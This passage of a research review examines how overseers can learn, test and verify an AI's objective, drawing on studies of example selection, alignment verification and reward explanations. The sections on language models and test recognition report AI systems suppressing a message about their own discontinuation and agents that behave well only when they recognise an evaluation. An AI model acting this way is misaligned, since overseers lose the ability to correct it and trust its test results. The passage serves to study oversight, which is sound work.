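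These effects are larger than those in most of the studies on objectives, but participants had to judge skill rather than objectives, because all three players had trained for the same game score. *HIGHLIGHTS* is typical in this respect. According to *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), earlier user studies dealt mainly with how proficient an agent seemed and whether to trust it.

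High-stakes moments may be a poor choice for teaching an objective. If the delivery robot can take only the direct route or the detour, the two differ by just 1 point on the maps with *d* = 2 and *d* = 4. They differ by 27 points on the map with *d* = 30, so an algorithm that selects for high stakes would choose that map. But the robot's crossing there shows only that its mud penalty is no more than 30. The other two maps together limit the penalty to a narrow range, and they are the ones where the robot is closest to indifferent.

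High-stakes examples are better suited to helping people decide when to take over. In their 2018 study of critical states, Huang and colleagues trained two driving policies that crashed about equally often, but one failed in some simple traffic situations. Sixty people learned about both policies by seeing ten critical states from each, random states, or a minute of continuous driving. Only those who saw critical states took control significantly more often from the worse policy than from the better one (*p* = 0.001). Their trust ratings also tended to favour the better policy, but not significantly. They took control less often overall than the other groups, so the examples made them more willing to rely on both policies, including the flawed one.

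An earlier experiment in the same paper tested whether people notice what is missing from a set of examples. Seventy-two people judged players of the video game Pong. Those whose examples included a mistake trusted the player much less than those who saw only correct play (*p* < 0.0001). Another group saw examples that left out an important situation, an omission meant to suggest that the player had not learned to handle it. This group's reported trust did not fall significantly, and there was only weak evidence that its members took control more often (*p* = 0.11).

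The Pac-Man study found something similar. In one comparison, participants chose the better player more often with high-stakes clips than with random ones, but they were no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that people assume a short summary is sufficient because they do not know what it leaves out.

### Learning when to step in

Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, chose examples for people who have to decide when to take over from an AI. Their simulated car drove well in three lanes of a highway, but in the leftmost lane it could only repeat a single action, either speeding up or slowing down. They scored each set of five clips by training a learner model, a program that learns to imitate the car, on that set and measuring how well it predicted the car's actions on other drives.

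The study's 160 participants saw either a high-scoring or a low-scoring set of examples, then chose which of two situations called for taking over. Those who saw the high-scoring set did better (*p* = 0.02) and were more likely to recognise the problem in the left lane. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because a low-scoring set is likely to be worse than a random one.

The team's pilot study found a bias that the learner model did not include. Participants had to pick out the car they had seen from among others. If the clips contained a crash, they tended to choose a car that crashed, whatever its speed or lane changes. A few dramatic examples could therefore outweigh what the other examples show.

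The same question arises when an AI gives advice and a person must decide whether to accept it. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag) used an AI that answered questions about short passages of text. Its model of how people learn assumes that they remember whether they should have relied on the AI in each example and apply the same rule to similar cases. For each of nine examples, participants answered the question, saw the correct answer and the AI's, and looked at two contrasting cases that showed where the lesson stopped applying. They then wrote their own rule, such as that the AI was bad at chemistry.

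Each of three groups had 50 people. The score, out of 100, measures how closely an answer's wording matches the correct answer's.

| Group | All answers | When people answered themselves | When they used the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught with chosen examples | 58.2 | 67.6 | 50.7 |
| No teaching | 57.6 | 57.6 | 57.8 |

Teaching made almost no difference overall. The taught group did better when they answered for themselves but worse when they relied on the AI. The comparison somewhat favors the untaught group, who could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. The taught group had to decide from memory and their own notes.

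Only 25 of the 50 people in the taught group wrote the right lessons. Those 25 averaged 62.8 and the rest averaged 53.5, though some of that gap may be because the first 25 paid more attention. A third group of 50 learned from examples chosen by LIME, a method that highlights the words behind a model's predictions, and 14 of them wrote the right lessons. This group did not see the contrasting cases, so the choice of examples may not be the only reason fewer of them wrote the right lessons.

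The lessons were also unusually simple, because the AI was a simulation that was always right on some of its eleven topics and always wrong on the others. Mozannar and colleagues had first examined one of the best real systems for the task and found only a few small areas of error. If a system's mistakes follow no recognisable theme, there is no rule like "bad at chemistry" to teach.

### Teaching experts something new

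Most of these studies involved online workers learning about features they already understood. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) attempted the harder task of finding ideas in AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself superhuman chess, and trying to teach them to four leading grandmasters through chosen positions.

They first searched the program's internal activity for patterns that distinguished the plans it chose from those it rejected. They then kept only the patterns that contained something absent from human games and whose examples taught another AI to play better. Testing examples on a machine before showing them to people is an easy way to discard useless ones, although a machine may learn from examples that would baffle a person.

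In one position, most players would capture a pawn or piece with a rook, while AlphaZero moves its queen back to begin regrouping on the other side of the board. After studying such examples, all four grandmasters got better at finding AlphaZero's moves in positions that illustrated the same ideas. Their comments also suggested they understood its plans.

This is encouraging for an overseer who lacks some of the AI's concepts, since the grandmasters seem to have learned new ones from examples. But there were only four grandmasters, and they are among the best players in the world. They also already knew that AlphaZero was trying to win. The examples taught them how it pursued that goal, whereas an overseer may have to find out what the goal is.

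### How far the results carry

Of these experiments, only the 2017 driving study tested whether chosen examples prepare people better than random ones to predict what an objective would lead an AI to do. It found that they did, but the result was barely statistically significant. The other studies of objectives show that the choice of examples can matter, but the improvements depended on the task or the type of question. Even the best group in the 2022 robot study got fewer than half of the hard questions right.

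More recent work has not always found larger effects or used larger samples. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 people rated summaries of how several AI agents work together. They rated the new summaries as slightly more complete than simpler ones, but their ratings of other qualities did not differ significantly. The paper also points out that when there are several agents, a summary of what each is most likely to do separately may not show what they are most likely to do together.

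The conditions made the task easier for learners. The agents had only a handful of features, which Lee and colleagues named in advance, and participants in Lage and colleagues' study could see the examples while answering. An overseer might have to recall them weeks later, during an incident.

On the other hand, a professional overseer would have more time, training and motivation than someone earning a few dollars for an online task. The grandmasters' progress suggests that expertise helps, but none of these studies compared experts with novices. It is also unclear whether better predictions would lead to better oversight. The participants who learned about objectives had to predict what the agent would do, but they never had to judge whether its objective was the intended one.

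## Which examples reveal that an AI's objective is the wrong one?

An example reveals that an AI's objective is wrong if the AI acts differently than it would under the intended objective. On the muddy maps, the robot's penalty of 3 and the owner's intended penalty of 7 lead to different routes only on the two maps where the detour takes 4 or 6 extra steps. On the other thirteen, the owner would see nothing wrong. An owner who watches the robot on one randomly chosen map each day will wait 7.5 days on average for a revealing one, and has a 24% chance of seeing none in ten days.

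Finding such an example is a smaller task than learning the whole objective. An overseer who sees the robot cross at *d* = 6 knows it doesn't do what its owner wants, but can't tell whether its penalty for mud is 5, 3 or 0.

### Exposing and certifying

One revealing example is enough to expose a misaligned robot, but to certify an aligned one, the owner has to rule out every way its objective could be wrong. For robots that differ only in their penalty for mud, the maps with *d* = 6 and *d* = 8 are enough. A robot that detours at 6 and crosses at 8 has a penalty between 6 and 8, and every penalty in that range produces the routes the owner wants on all fifteen maps.

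| Robot's penalty for mud | Maps that reveal a difference | At *d* = 6 | At *d* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4, 6 | crosses (wrong) | crosses |
| 5 | 6 | crosses (wrong) | crosses |
| 7 | none | detours | crosses |
| 9 | 8 | detours | detours (wrong) |
| 19 | 8, 10, … 18 | detours | detours (wrong) |

The pair works because, for every misaligned robot in the family, at least one of the two maps reveals that the robot's objective is wrong. The pair is also the teaching set for the intended penalty of 7, so the owner can work out which maps to use without knowing anything about the robot.

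A certificate depends on more assumptions than a revealing example does. If the robot might follow any pattern, the owner has to check all fifteen maps. The certificate can also fail on new maps. A robot with a penalty of 6.5 passes both tests, but it would cross three muddy cells where the owner wants a 20-step detour. A revealing example requires no assumption about the family, only that the owner knows which route they wanted and is satisfied that the wrong one was not a slip or a failure of planning.

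### A "driver's test" for robots

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, develop a general theory of such certificates. They want a short "driver's test" that a person could give to any robot. A robot's policy π counts as ε-aligned if, from every state *x*,

*V*\*(*x*) − *V*^π(*x*) ≤ ε

Here *V*\*(*x*) is the highest expected reward any policy can achieve from *x*, and *V*^π(*x*) is the expected reward of the robot's policy from *x*, both measured by the human's reward function. Exact alignment means that ε is zero. A good test uses as few questions as possible while rarely passing misaligned robots or failing aligned ones.

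By the owner's scoring, the delivery robot loses 3 points at *d* = 4, where it crosses for a penalty of 7 instead of detouring for a penalty of 4, and it loses 1 point at *d* = 6. It is therefore aligned for an owner who tolerates a loss of 3 points, but not for one who tolerates only 2. The test maps can be further apart if the owner tolerates a larger loss. For an owner who tolerates a loss of 2, the right pair of test maps is *d* = 4 and *d* = 10, because a robot that passes both can lose at most 1 point on any of the fifteen maps.

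For exact alignment, Brown and colleagues start from the inequalities that define a behavioural equivalence class, but they use the human's best policy and make the inequalities strict. For every state *x*, every action *a* that is best by the human's reward function and every action *b* that is not, the robot's weights **w**′ must satisfy:

**w**′ · (μ(*x*, *a*) − μ(*x*, *b*)) > 0

The weights that satisfy all of these form what the paper calls the aligned reward polytope. On the muddy maps, it is the wedge where 6*s* > *m* and *m* > 8*s*. The inequalities are strict because a robot with a penalty of exactly 6 is indifferent at *d* = 6, so it might detour during the test and cross the next day. Strict inequalities also exclude the all-zero reward, which fits any policy. If the robot's weights are inside the polytope, each action the human considers best scores higher than every other action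 under those weights, so a robot that plans perfectly never picks a wrong one.

The effort needed to check whether a robot's weights lie in the polytope depends on what the tester can ask. In the table, *k* is the number of features and *n* is the largest number of states that a single action can lead to.

| What the tester asks for | Questions needed | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | 1 | 1 |
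| The reward in particular states | up to *k* | 2 |
| Expected future reward from states and actions | up to *k*(*n* + 1) | up to 4 |
| Which of two routes the robot prefers | grows logarithmically, with random pairs of routes | 2, if well chosen |

The delivery robot would report a reward of −1 for a dry cell and −4 for a muddy one, from which the tester could work out the weights −1 and −3. Questions about expected future reward take more work because the tester has to subtract the value of what comes next to find the reward for the current state.

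All of this assumes that the robot is rational, meaning it always takes an action that is best by its own reward function. If a robot had the intended penalty but its planner missed detours of more than 2 extra steps, it would pass a test of its weights and still cross the mud at *d* = 4. A tester who watched it on the map would notice the problem, though watching also has limits.

### Why single actions cannot certify a robot

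Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observed actions can establish exact alignment if the tester knows nothing else about the robot, because the robot may act partly at random. A robot that wrongly crosses at *d* = 6 a tenth of the time has a 12% chance of passing twenty tests in a row on that map. Running 44 tests lowers that chance below 1%, but no finite number of tests lowers it to zero, and a robot that errs less often requires more tests.

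The tester can still aim for a good approximate test by choosing the right states. The paper compares three ways of choosing them, all computed from the human's reward function:

- Critical states are those where the best action beats the average action by more than some threshold.
- Set Cover Optimal Teaching, the algorithm from Brown and Niekum, finds the routes that would best teach the human's objective. The tester then asks what the robot would do at each state along them.
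- The polytope method removes redundant inequalities and asks only about the states that the remaining ones come from.

An aligned robot passes all of these tests by design, so the only possible error is to pass a misaligned one.

In one example, a robot has to reach a goal on an island without entering the water. The goal is worth 50, each ordinary cell −1 and each water cell −50. An overseer can verify any rational robot there with two questions about its preferences: whether it would rather go to the goal than visit more ordinary cells, and whether it would rather cross ordinary cells than water. The polytope method also needs only two questions, about actions in two states. The teaching algorithm picks a route that starts near the water and includes several redundant states. Most of the critical states are also redundant.

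Tests based on weights or preferences made no mistakes when used on random grids to catch misaligned robots that had random reward functions. Among the methods that ask about actions, the teaching algorithm was the most accurate, with only occasional errors. The polytope method needed fewer questions but passed more misaligned robots. The critical-state test needed more questions on larger grids, even when the objective was no more complicated.

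Choosing high-stakes examples works as poorly for testing an objective as for teaching one. On the muddy maps, a threshold just low enough to include *d* = 4 would select thirteen maps but leave out the two that certify the robot. However, a robot that goes wrong only on those two maps loses just 1 point each time.

### Tests built from a person's preferences

Many people can say which of two drives they prefer, though few could write down a reward function for driving. Brown and colleagues used such preferences to build tests in a driving simulator. They removed questions that were duplicates, that compared drives that seemed almost equally good, or whose answers followed from the others. A candidate reward function passed if it gave the same answers as the person.

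With a simulated person, the best tests classified every candidate correctly, and one of them had been cut from a hundred questions to six. Collecting more than fifty preferences added little. But a candidate counted as aligned if it agreed with the simulated person's reward function on the clear-cut questions in a pool of more than a thousand. The six questions predicted the result of a much longer questionnaire of the same kind, and nobody checked how the candidates would drive.

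A pilot with real preferences reached 72% accuracy on a set of candidates intended to be about half aligned and half misaligned. The researchers supplied the preferences themselves. They labelled a candidate as aligned if one drive optimal under its reward function looked reasonable to them, a procedure the paper calls "unjustified" because it ignores situations that a reasonable drive would seldom reach. The 72% was also the best result across a range of tolerances. The pilot suggests that people's preferences contain information a test can use, but it is weak evidence of how accurate such a test could be.

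A robot can also fail preference questions even if it behaves perfectly. The owner would rather see the robot cross three muddy cells, for a penalty of 21, than take a 30-step detour. A robot with a penalty of 11 per cell would choose the detour. But if a direct dry route is available, the robot takes it, as the owner wants, so the disagreement doesn't affect its behavior. When the researchers generated extra questions at random, the tests became so strict that almost no candidate passed.

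### Two environments that cover all the others

The tests so far certify a robot for one environment, or for a list of environments that the tester already has. The paper also proves that a tester who can build any environment can use just two to verify ε-alignment in every environment with the same states and the same intended reward for each state.

The construction uses gambles. Suppose the owner rates a state at 0.6, on a scale where their worst state is 0 and their best is 1. In one environment, the robot can stay in that state forever or take a gamble with a 59.5% chance of the best state and a 40.5% chance of the worst, and it should stay. In the other environment, the gamble has a 60.5% chance of the best state, and the robot should take it. Every other state has a similar pair of gambles, with chances of the best state just below and just above the owner's rating.

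If a robot chooses correctly everywhere, its rating of every state is within 0.005 of the owner's. At worst, it underrates every state on the best route by that much, overrates every state on another route by the same amount, and so takes the worse route. If each step of delay multiplies rewards by γ = 0.9, this loses at most 0.1 out of a possible total of 10. Keeping the loss within ε requires gambles within ε(1 − γ)/2 of each rating, so the gambles have to be very precise if the robot looks far ahead.

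Amin and Singh used the same kind of gamble to discover an unknown reward function, which took about 21 environments for 100 states. The owner needs only two environments because they already know the right answers and are just checking them. But with 100 states, the tester has to see 98 choices in each environment, including what the robot would do in states it might never visit.

The theorem also assumes that the robot is rational, even when it faces gambles unlike anything in its training. The proof shows that a robot that passes the test is aligned to within ε, but it doesn't rule out that a robot that fails might be too. No one could run this test on a real delivery robot, because no one could set up the required gambles over mud. Still, the result suggests that a tester who can change the environment should look for choices where the options score almost equally under the intended objective,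 as they do at *d* = 6 and *d* = 8.

### When the overseer cannot state the objective

An overseer may recognise bad behaviour without being able to write down what good behaviour is. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a program for designers in this position. The designer writes a reward function that works in the environments they have looked at so far. The program treats it as evidence of what the designer wants, and keeps a range of other reward functions that fit this evidence about as well. It then proposes the environment that should narrow the range most, and the designer looks at the result and revises the reward function.

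The owner of the delivery robot might have set the penalty to 3 after checking only the map with *d* = 2, where any penalty above 2 gives the right route. If all penalties from 2 to 14 seem equally plausible, the most informative map is *d* = 8, because half of those penalties call for a detour there. The robot crosses on that map and the owner approves, which leaves penalties from 2 to 8. The maps with *d* = 4 and *d* = 6 are then equally informative. On either map the robot crosses and the owner objects, so the second proposal reveals the error.

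In tests with simulated designers of a self-driving car's objective, this method led to better driving than using random environments or ones crowded with vehicles and obstacles. In one revealing environment, the car crashed on a fairly empty road with two other vehicles. The researchers also asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design reward functions. Designs made with the proposed environments broke the fewest of seven rules, such as those against colliding or leaving the road. In some of the proposed environments that the experts rated most highly as edge cases, the car broke no rules. In several of these, it narrowly missed another vehicle, which a checklist of violations would not have caught.

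Designers may also find it easier to handle one environment at a time. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) found that designers who wrote a separate reward function for each environment took 25.7% less time than those who had to find a single function for all of them, and that combining the separate functions led to 43.6% less regret.

*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) presents a method for choosing environments for a machine that is learning a person's goals. The method looks for the environment where even the best compromise policy for the reward functions still under consideration would lose the most reward on average. This avoids testing differences that never affect behaviour, and avoids impossible environments, where every policy does equally badly. An overseer trying to learn a machine's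 goals could use the same principle.

In the main example, someone walks through a maze with three goal squares and some lava, always heading for the nearest goal. Two walks through each of three chosen mazes were enough to locate all three goals and the lava. Watching repeated walks through the same maze revealed only the nearest goal. Random mazes also failed, and some had no route to any goal.

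The advantage was less consistent in four simulated control tasks, where the researchers tested the learned reward functions in new environments. Scores are scaled so that 100 is the expert's performance and 0 is that of random actions.

| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One fixed environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |
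| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Chosen environments did clearly better than random ones in the maze and swimming tasks. They did slightly worse in the other two tasks, but those differences are within the margin of error. Both chosen and random environments beat a single fixed one in nearly every case.

### Searching for rare failures

If an overseer can score outcomes, a program can search for revealing examples by looking for situations where the AI's regret is highest, even without a theory of what the wrong objective might be. On the muddy maps, regret is 3 at *d* = 4, 1 at *d* = 6 and zero everywhere else, so the search would pick *d* = 4.

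*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses this kind of search during training. In one of its tasks, a mouse has to find cheese that is usually in the top left corner of a maze. When trained on random mazes, the mouse learned to go to the corner instead of the cheese unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of the mazes. Programs that searched for high regret picked out these unusual mazes, so 1% was enough for the mouse to learn to find the cheese. The most capable version could compute the best possible score in each maze, and it worked in all three tasks at every nonzero share tested, down to one maze in 100,000.

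The search needs an accurate estimate of regret. When the program had to guess the best possible score from the agent's own past results, it did worse than ordinary training on a task with keys and chests. The agent had seldom scored well in the revealing mazes, so its poor results there looked close to the best possible. An overseer auditing an AI with such a search could face the same problem on any task the AI has never done properly. The search can also miss examples its generator never produces. When the training mazes included no revealing ones, the search succeeded only if it could create them by editing others.

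### Separating rival explanations in language models

A single example of misbehaviour does not show which wrong objective caused it, or whether an objective caused it at all. A language model that resists shutdown may have a tendency towards self-preservation, or the scenario may be so contrived that it could have pushed the model into almost anything. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) argues for separating such explanations by changing one feature of the situation and seeing whether the behaviour changes. If self-preservation is the cause, the behaviour should become less common when nothing threatens the model.

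The researchers built 11 environments in which models had a chance to engage in unsanctioned behaviour, meaning actions people would disapprove of. In one, an assistant that sorts a chief executive's messages could suppress a message recommending its own discontinuation. The researchers varied 12 factors independently. Six were strategic, such as a threat to the model or a conflict between its goals and people's, and six were non-strategic, such as the scenario's date or an instruction to act independently. From more than 600,000 samples across 23 models, they estimated how much each factor changed the odds of unsanctioned behaviour.

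Strategic and non-strategic factors predicted the behaviour about equally well. More capable models were not more sensitive to strategic factors overall, though they tended to be more sensitive to goal conflicts, with large differences between models. A researcher who looked only at the strategic factors could have concluded that the models were pursuing their own goals, even though ordinary instructions explained the behaviour about as well. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that the split between the two kinds of factor is a judgement call.

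Järviniemi and colleagues also warn that searching for revealing examples can produce misleading evidence. Suppose a researcher keeps rewriting a scenario in which the model is under threat until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat and finds that it misbehaves less. The drop may not indicate self-preservation, because the researcher kept the version with the threat for having produced misbehaviour, partly by luck, and almost any change would probably have lowered the rate. They therefore tested their revisions on random combinations of factors and on randomly chosen models. The problem matters less to someone who only wants to show that a failure can happen.

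Scenarios can come from real use instead of being invented. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a program that runs a model on real users' conversations, picks out unexpected responses and edits the prompts to find out what caused them. The program judges an explanation by whether it helps predict what the model does when the prompt changes, and an overseer would want the same from an account of the model's objective.

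### Agents that can recognise a test

An agent that recognises a fixed test can easily beat it. A delivery robot could behave as if its penalty were 7 on the maps with *d* = 6 and *d* = 8, pass, and cross the mud at *d* = 4 from then on. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) states more generally that no finite set of behavioural tests can distinguish between two hypotheses about an AI that predict the same behaviour under evaluation and different behaviour elsewhere. Better test design does not remove this limit if behaviour is the only evidence. The paper concludes that such tests bound behaviour within the conditions they cover, and should not be taken to detect what an AI is committed to.

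Testers can make tests harder to tell apart from real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated tasks that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use, although it lists awareness of evaluation among its limitations. The owner of the delivery robot could also draw test maps at random from the fifteen and keep the choice secret. This would take more tests than the ideal pair but give the robot less to recognise. A wrong route would still be evidence against the robot, because a robot that behaves well only to pass has no reason to fail on purpose.

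## Do words, numbers or formulas convey an objective better than examples?

Words and numbers can convey an objective faster than examples if the description is short and accurate and the overseer can use it to predict what the AI will do. An overseer who knows that the delivery robot loses 1 point per step and 3 per muddy cell can predict its route on all fifteen maps. They can also predict that it will take an 8-step detour around three muddy cells, which the two teaching maps weren't enough to determine.

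But unlike a genuine demonstration, a description can misrepresent how an agent behaves. The agent that ran past the coin had earned reward only for coins, so an overseer who relied on an accurate description of its reward function would still have predicted the wrong behaviour.

### Listing the weights

Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah compared many ways of explaining a reward function. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) sets out their plan, which covers six kinds of explanation, some based on features and weights and others on behaviour, and four measures of understanding. Two measures from their later work capture different kinds of understanding.

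The first, feature ranking, has people put the features in order of importance. It breaks each order into pairwise comparisons, then divides the number that appear in both the person's order and the true one by the number that appear in either:

FR = |*W*_person ∩ *W*_true| / |*W*_person ∪ *W*_true|

If the true order is mud, gravel, steps and the person answers mud, steps, gravel, the two orders together contain four distinct comparisons and share two of them, so the score is 0.5.

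The second, best demonstration, has people draw the route they think is best under the reward function:

BD = 1 − (*R*_best − *R*_person) / (*R*_best − *R*_worst)

If the best route scores −10, the worst −30 and the person's −15, the result is 0.75.

A high score on the first measure does not guarantee good predictions. When steps and mud are the only features to rank, anyone who knows that a muddy cell counts for more than a step gets a perfect score, but may not know whether the robot detours when *d* is 4. The owner's intended penalty of 7 gives the same ranking as the robot's penalty of 3, so this measure can't detect the misalignment. In the doctoral thesis *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) found that the four measures reflect two separate components, one for agreement about features and one for agreement about behaviour.

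*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) found that as the number of features grew, people understood the reward less well and their mental workload rose. Direct information about the reward was effective at every level of complexity, but complete or nearly complete information came with a higher workload. Abstractions, which group related features, were the next most effective, and for complex rewards they also came with lower workload and better ratings. For example, an abstraction might replace a robot's separate penalties for mud, puddles and wet grass with the single statement that it avoids wet ground.

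Tests of feature knowledge favour direct information, because someone who has just read the weights only has to remember them. Predicting behaviour is harder because it also takes planning.

### Understanding against workload

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, express this trade-off as a formula. The information bottleneck is a method for compressing data while keeping what helps to predict something else. Let *X* be the features of a state, *Y* its reward, and *Z* the group in which a description places it. The method looks for the grouping that maximises:

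I(*Y*; *Z*) − β I(*X*; *Z*)

The first term, informativeness, is the number of bits the group reveals about the reward. The second, complexity, is the number of bits it retains about the features, and β sets how heavily complexity counts against a description. The researchers also measure distortion, the average squared error of the best possible prediction of the reward from the group.

Suppose the robot crosses eight equally common kinds of ground. For each cell it crosses, it loses 1 point on four of the kinds, 3 points on two and 4 points on the other two.

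| Description | Complexity | Informativeness | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One average for all ground | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1.69 |
| Two groups, cheap and expensive | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.125 |
| Three groups, one per penalty | 1.5 bits | 1.5 bits | 0 |
| All eight kinds listed separately | 3 bits | 1.5 bits | 0 |

Listing all eight kinds doubles the complexity of the three-group description and adds no information about the reward. With β at 0.1, the three-group description scores 1.35 and the full list scores 1.2.

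Sanneman and colleagues tested whether these quantities correspond to what people experience. Fifty-one people completed an experiment with a 5-by-5 grid of rewards, and 47 completed one in which the reward depended on colour. Heat maps divided the squares or colours into one to eight groups. Some maps used a misleading grouping, such as by column instead of by reward, so that distortion could vary while complexity stayed the same.

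| Correlation | Grid, two reward functions | Colours, two reward functions |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion and feature ranking | −0.83, −0.97 | −0.47, −0.40 |
| Distortion and best demonstration | −0.68, −0.63 | not significant |
| Complexity and workload | 0.53, 0.23 | 0.24, 0.18 |

Only the first of the four workload correlations was significant on its own, but workload rose significantly with complexity in both experiments once the analysis allowed for differences between participants. The results for demonstrations with colours may have been weak because people had to translate from the heat map to the separate grid on which they drew their routes. Some people also found the best route by guessing.

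The formula has a drawback for oversight because it groups together whatever the AI treats alike. The delivery robot's owner would very much want to know if it treated flower beds like paving, but the formula would put both in the same group. A label such as "ordinary ground" would then hide the problem unless the owner could see everything in the group.

### Choosing what to say

When a plan is described in words, the order of the description can affect how soon an overseer identifies the goal. Persiani and Hellström (2025), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, had ten people read a simulated warehouse robot's plan one action at a time and guess which of three goals it had. Their algorithm started with the actions, such as picking up a red circle, that best distinguished the plan from plans for other goals. With this ordering, 85% of guesses were right after a fifth of the plan,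 or about two actions. People needed about half the plan to reach that level when they read it backwards, and nearly all of it when they read it in order.

The goals were single errands, however, and stating the errand outright would have been quicker still.

Naming a feature can also draw people's attention to something they would miss by just watching the robot. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) studied people teaching a robot arm to carry a mug. Twelve participants gave new demonstrations after each of three prompts: a plain request, a run of the robot's current best motion, and a message naming the feature the robot was uncertain about, such as distance from a laptop. On average, the learned reward improved by 0.021 on a normalised scale after the message, but worsened by 0.018 after the plain request and by 0.016 after the run.

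That gain also depended on the learning algorithm, which, after the message, gave extra weight to the named feature in the new demonstrations. When the researchers applied the same weighting under all three prompts, the differences were no longer significant. Without the weighting, the reward got slightly worse even after the message.

Naming the feature had a clearer effect on what people noticed. After watching the robot's motion, participants often misidentified the feature that needed attention, but after reading the feature's name, they overwhelmingly reported emphasising the right one. The robot always named the right feature in this study, so the results do not show what happens when it names the wrong one.

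### Putting numbers on behaviour

Showing the rewards for two different routes can convey weights that a route alone leaves uncertain. Suppose the direct route takes 6 steps, crosses one muddy cell and gets a reward of −9, while a dry detour of 10 steps gets −10. The detour has no mud, so each step must subtract 1 point, and the muddy cell must subtract another 3. One map is then enough to find both weights exactly. The choice between the routes doesn't have to be close, so the map with *d* = 30 would work just as well.

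Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, use such contrasts for reward functions that a neural network has learned. Their algorithm takes part of an agent's path, generates an alternative from the same starting point, and shows the average reward of each. It prefers pairs that meet six criteria:

- The two rewards differ a lot.
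- The paths are otherwise similar.
- The pair adds something to earlier pairs.
- The starting point is one where the choice of action matters.
- The alternative is realistic.
- Both paths are short.

The researchers tested the method in a simulated burning building, with a second neural network standing in for the human learner. After training on 800 pairs, this network's predictions for new paths had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the actual rewards. A large difference in reward was the criterion most closely linked to better learning. No people took part, and few overseers would study 800 pairs. Some evidence suggests that people benefit from contrasts in other settings. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a large experiment on people working with AI agents, reports benefits from counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have happened under different conditions.

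Explanations can also reveal errors about situations missing from the examples. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) describes a car that has learned from drives in which dogs always appeared with people. It may have learned to stop for people and dogs together, when the designer wants it to stop for either. No drive distinguishes these rules. But a tester can ask why stopping in a familiar scene earns a high reward, and see that the dogs count for little. The tester rejects the explanation, compares it with one from another candidate reward function, and picks the better one. The program then updates its estimate of the reward function and repeats the process.

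If the reward is a weighted sum, one correct list of weights removes all the ambiguity. By contrast, each comparison halves the remaining possibilities on average under idealised assumptions, so it takes seven to remove 99% of them. The form of the explanation also matters, because some explanations showed how strongly a feature counted but not whether it counted for or against. In one simulated task, these explanations showed that lava was important but not that it was bad.

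Mahmud and colleagues tested the method in five simulated domains, where it generally improved predictions in new situations, whereas adding more drives or routes of the same kind had stopped helping. They report no study with human testers. Their experiments used 64 comparisons for simple rewards and 256 for complex ones, which would be a lot of work for a person.

### Checking formal rules

A formal rule states exactly the conditions an AI's behaviour must meet, and researchers often describe such rules as easy for people to interpret. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) reviewed 25 papers that made this claim and found that none had tested it on anyone but its own authors. They then tested it on 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods.

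The rules used signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions that must hold throughout some period or at some point during it. A rule for the delivery robot might require it to stay off muddy cells from step 0 to step 20 and to reach the door by step 20. In the experiment, the rules constrained one team in a game of capture the flag. Participants had to decide whether obeying a rule guaranteed a win, could still lead to a loss, or was impossible.

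They averaged 45% correct, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing among the three answers would give 33%. But half of the rules were valid, so someone who approved every rule without reading it could expect to score 50%.

Participants leaned towards approval. They were usually right about valid rules and usually wrong about rules that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. For an overseer, wrongly approving a system is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting one, because the approved system can fail.

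Participants saw some rules as formulas, some in English and some as decision trees. The format made no significant difference to accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols were not the whole problem. Familiarity with formal methods helped only modestly (a correlation of 0.28), but the task was new to everyone, and experience might help more. The task was also harder in one respect than reading a reward function, because a rule can permit many plans and participants had to consider them all.

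### Replacing the explanation with a score

Even specialists can struggle to predict behaviour from a reward function. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for an agent that needs food and water. The practitioners could watch clips of 12 example runs and see how an expert had ranked them. They chose the reward function that trained the better agent 65% of the time with only this help, 93% when they also had an alignment score for each function, and 95% when they had both the score and a plot of the rankings. They also reported a lower workload with the score.

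The score, called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, measures how well a reward function's preferences between runs match a person's. If there are no ties, it is:

(agreements − disagreements) / (number of pairs compared)

Suppose the owner says which of the two routes they prefer on each muddy map. The robot's reward function agrees with the owner on thirteen maps and disagrees on two, for a score of 11/15, or 0.73. If the owner compared routes only on the maps where *d* is 8 or more, the score would be 1. The score therefore depends on the choice of examples as much as a demonstration does.

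The rise from 65% to 93% shows that people can follow a good score. This is useful, but it doesn't show that they understood the objective, because they did not have to predict what either agent would do. The expert's ranking actually came from the task's own measure of success, and the reported times don't include the time spent ranking the runs.

### Feeling that one understands

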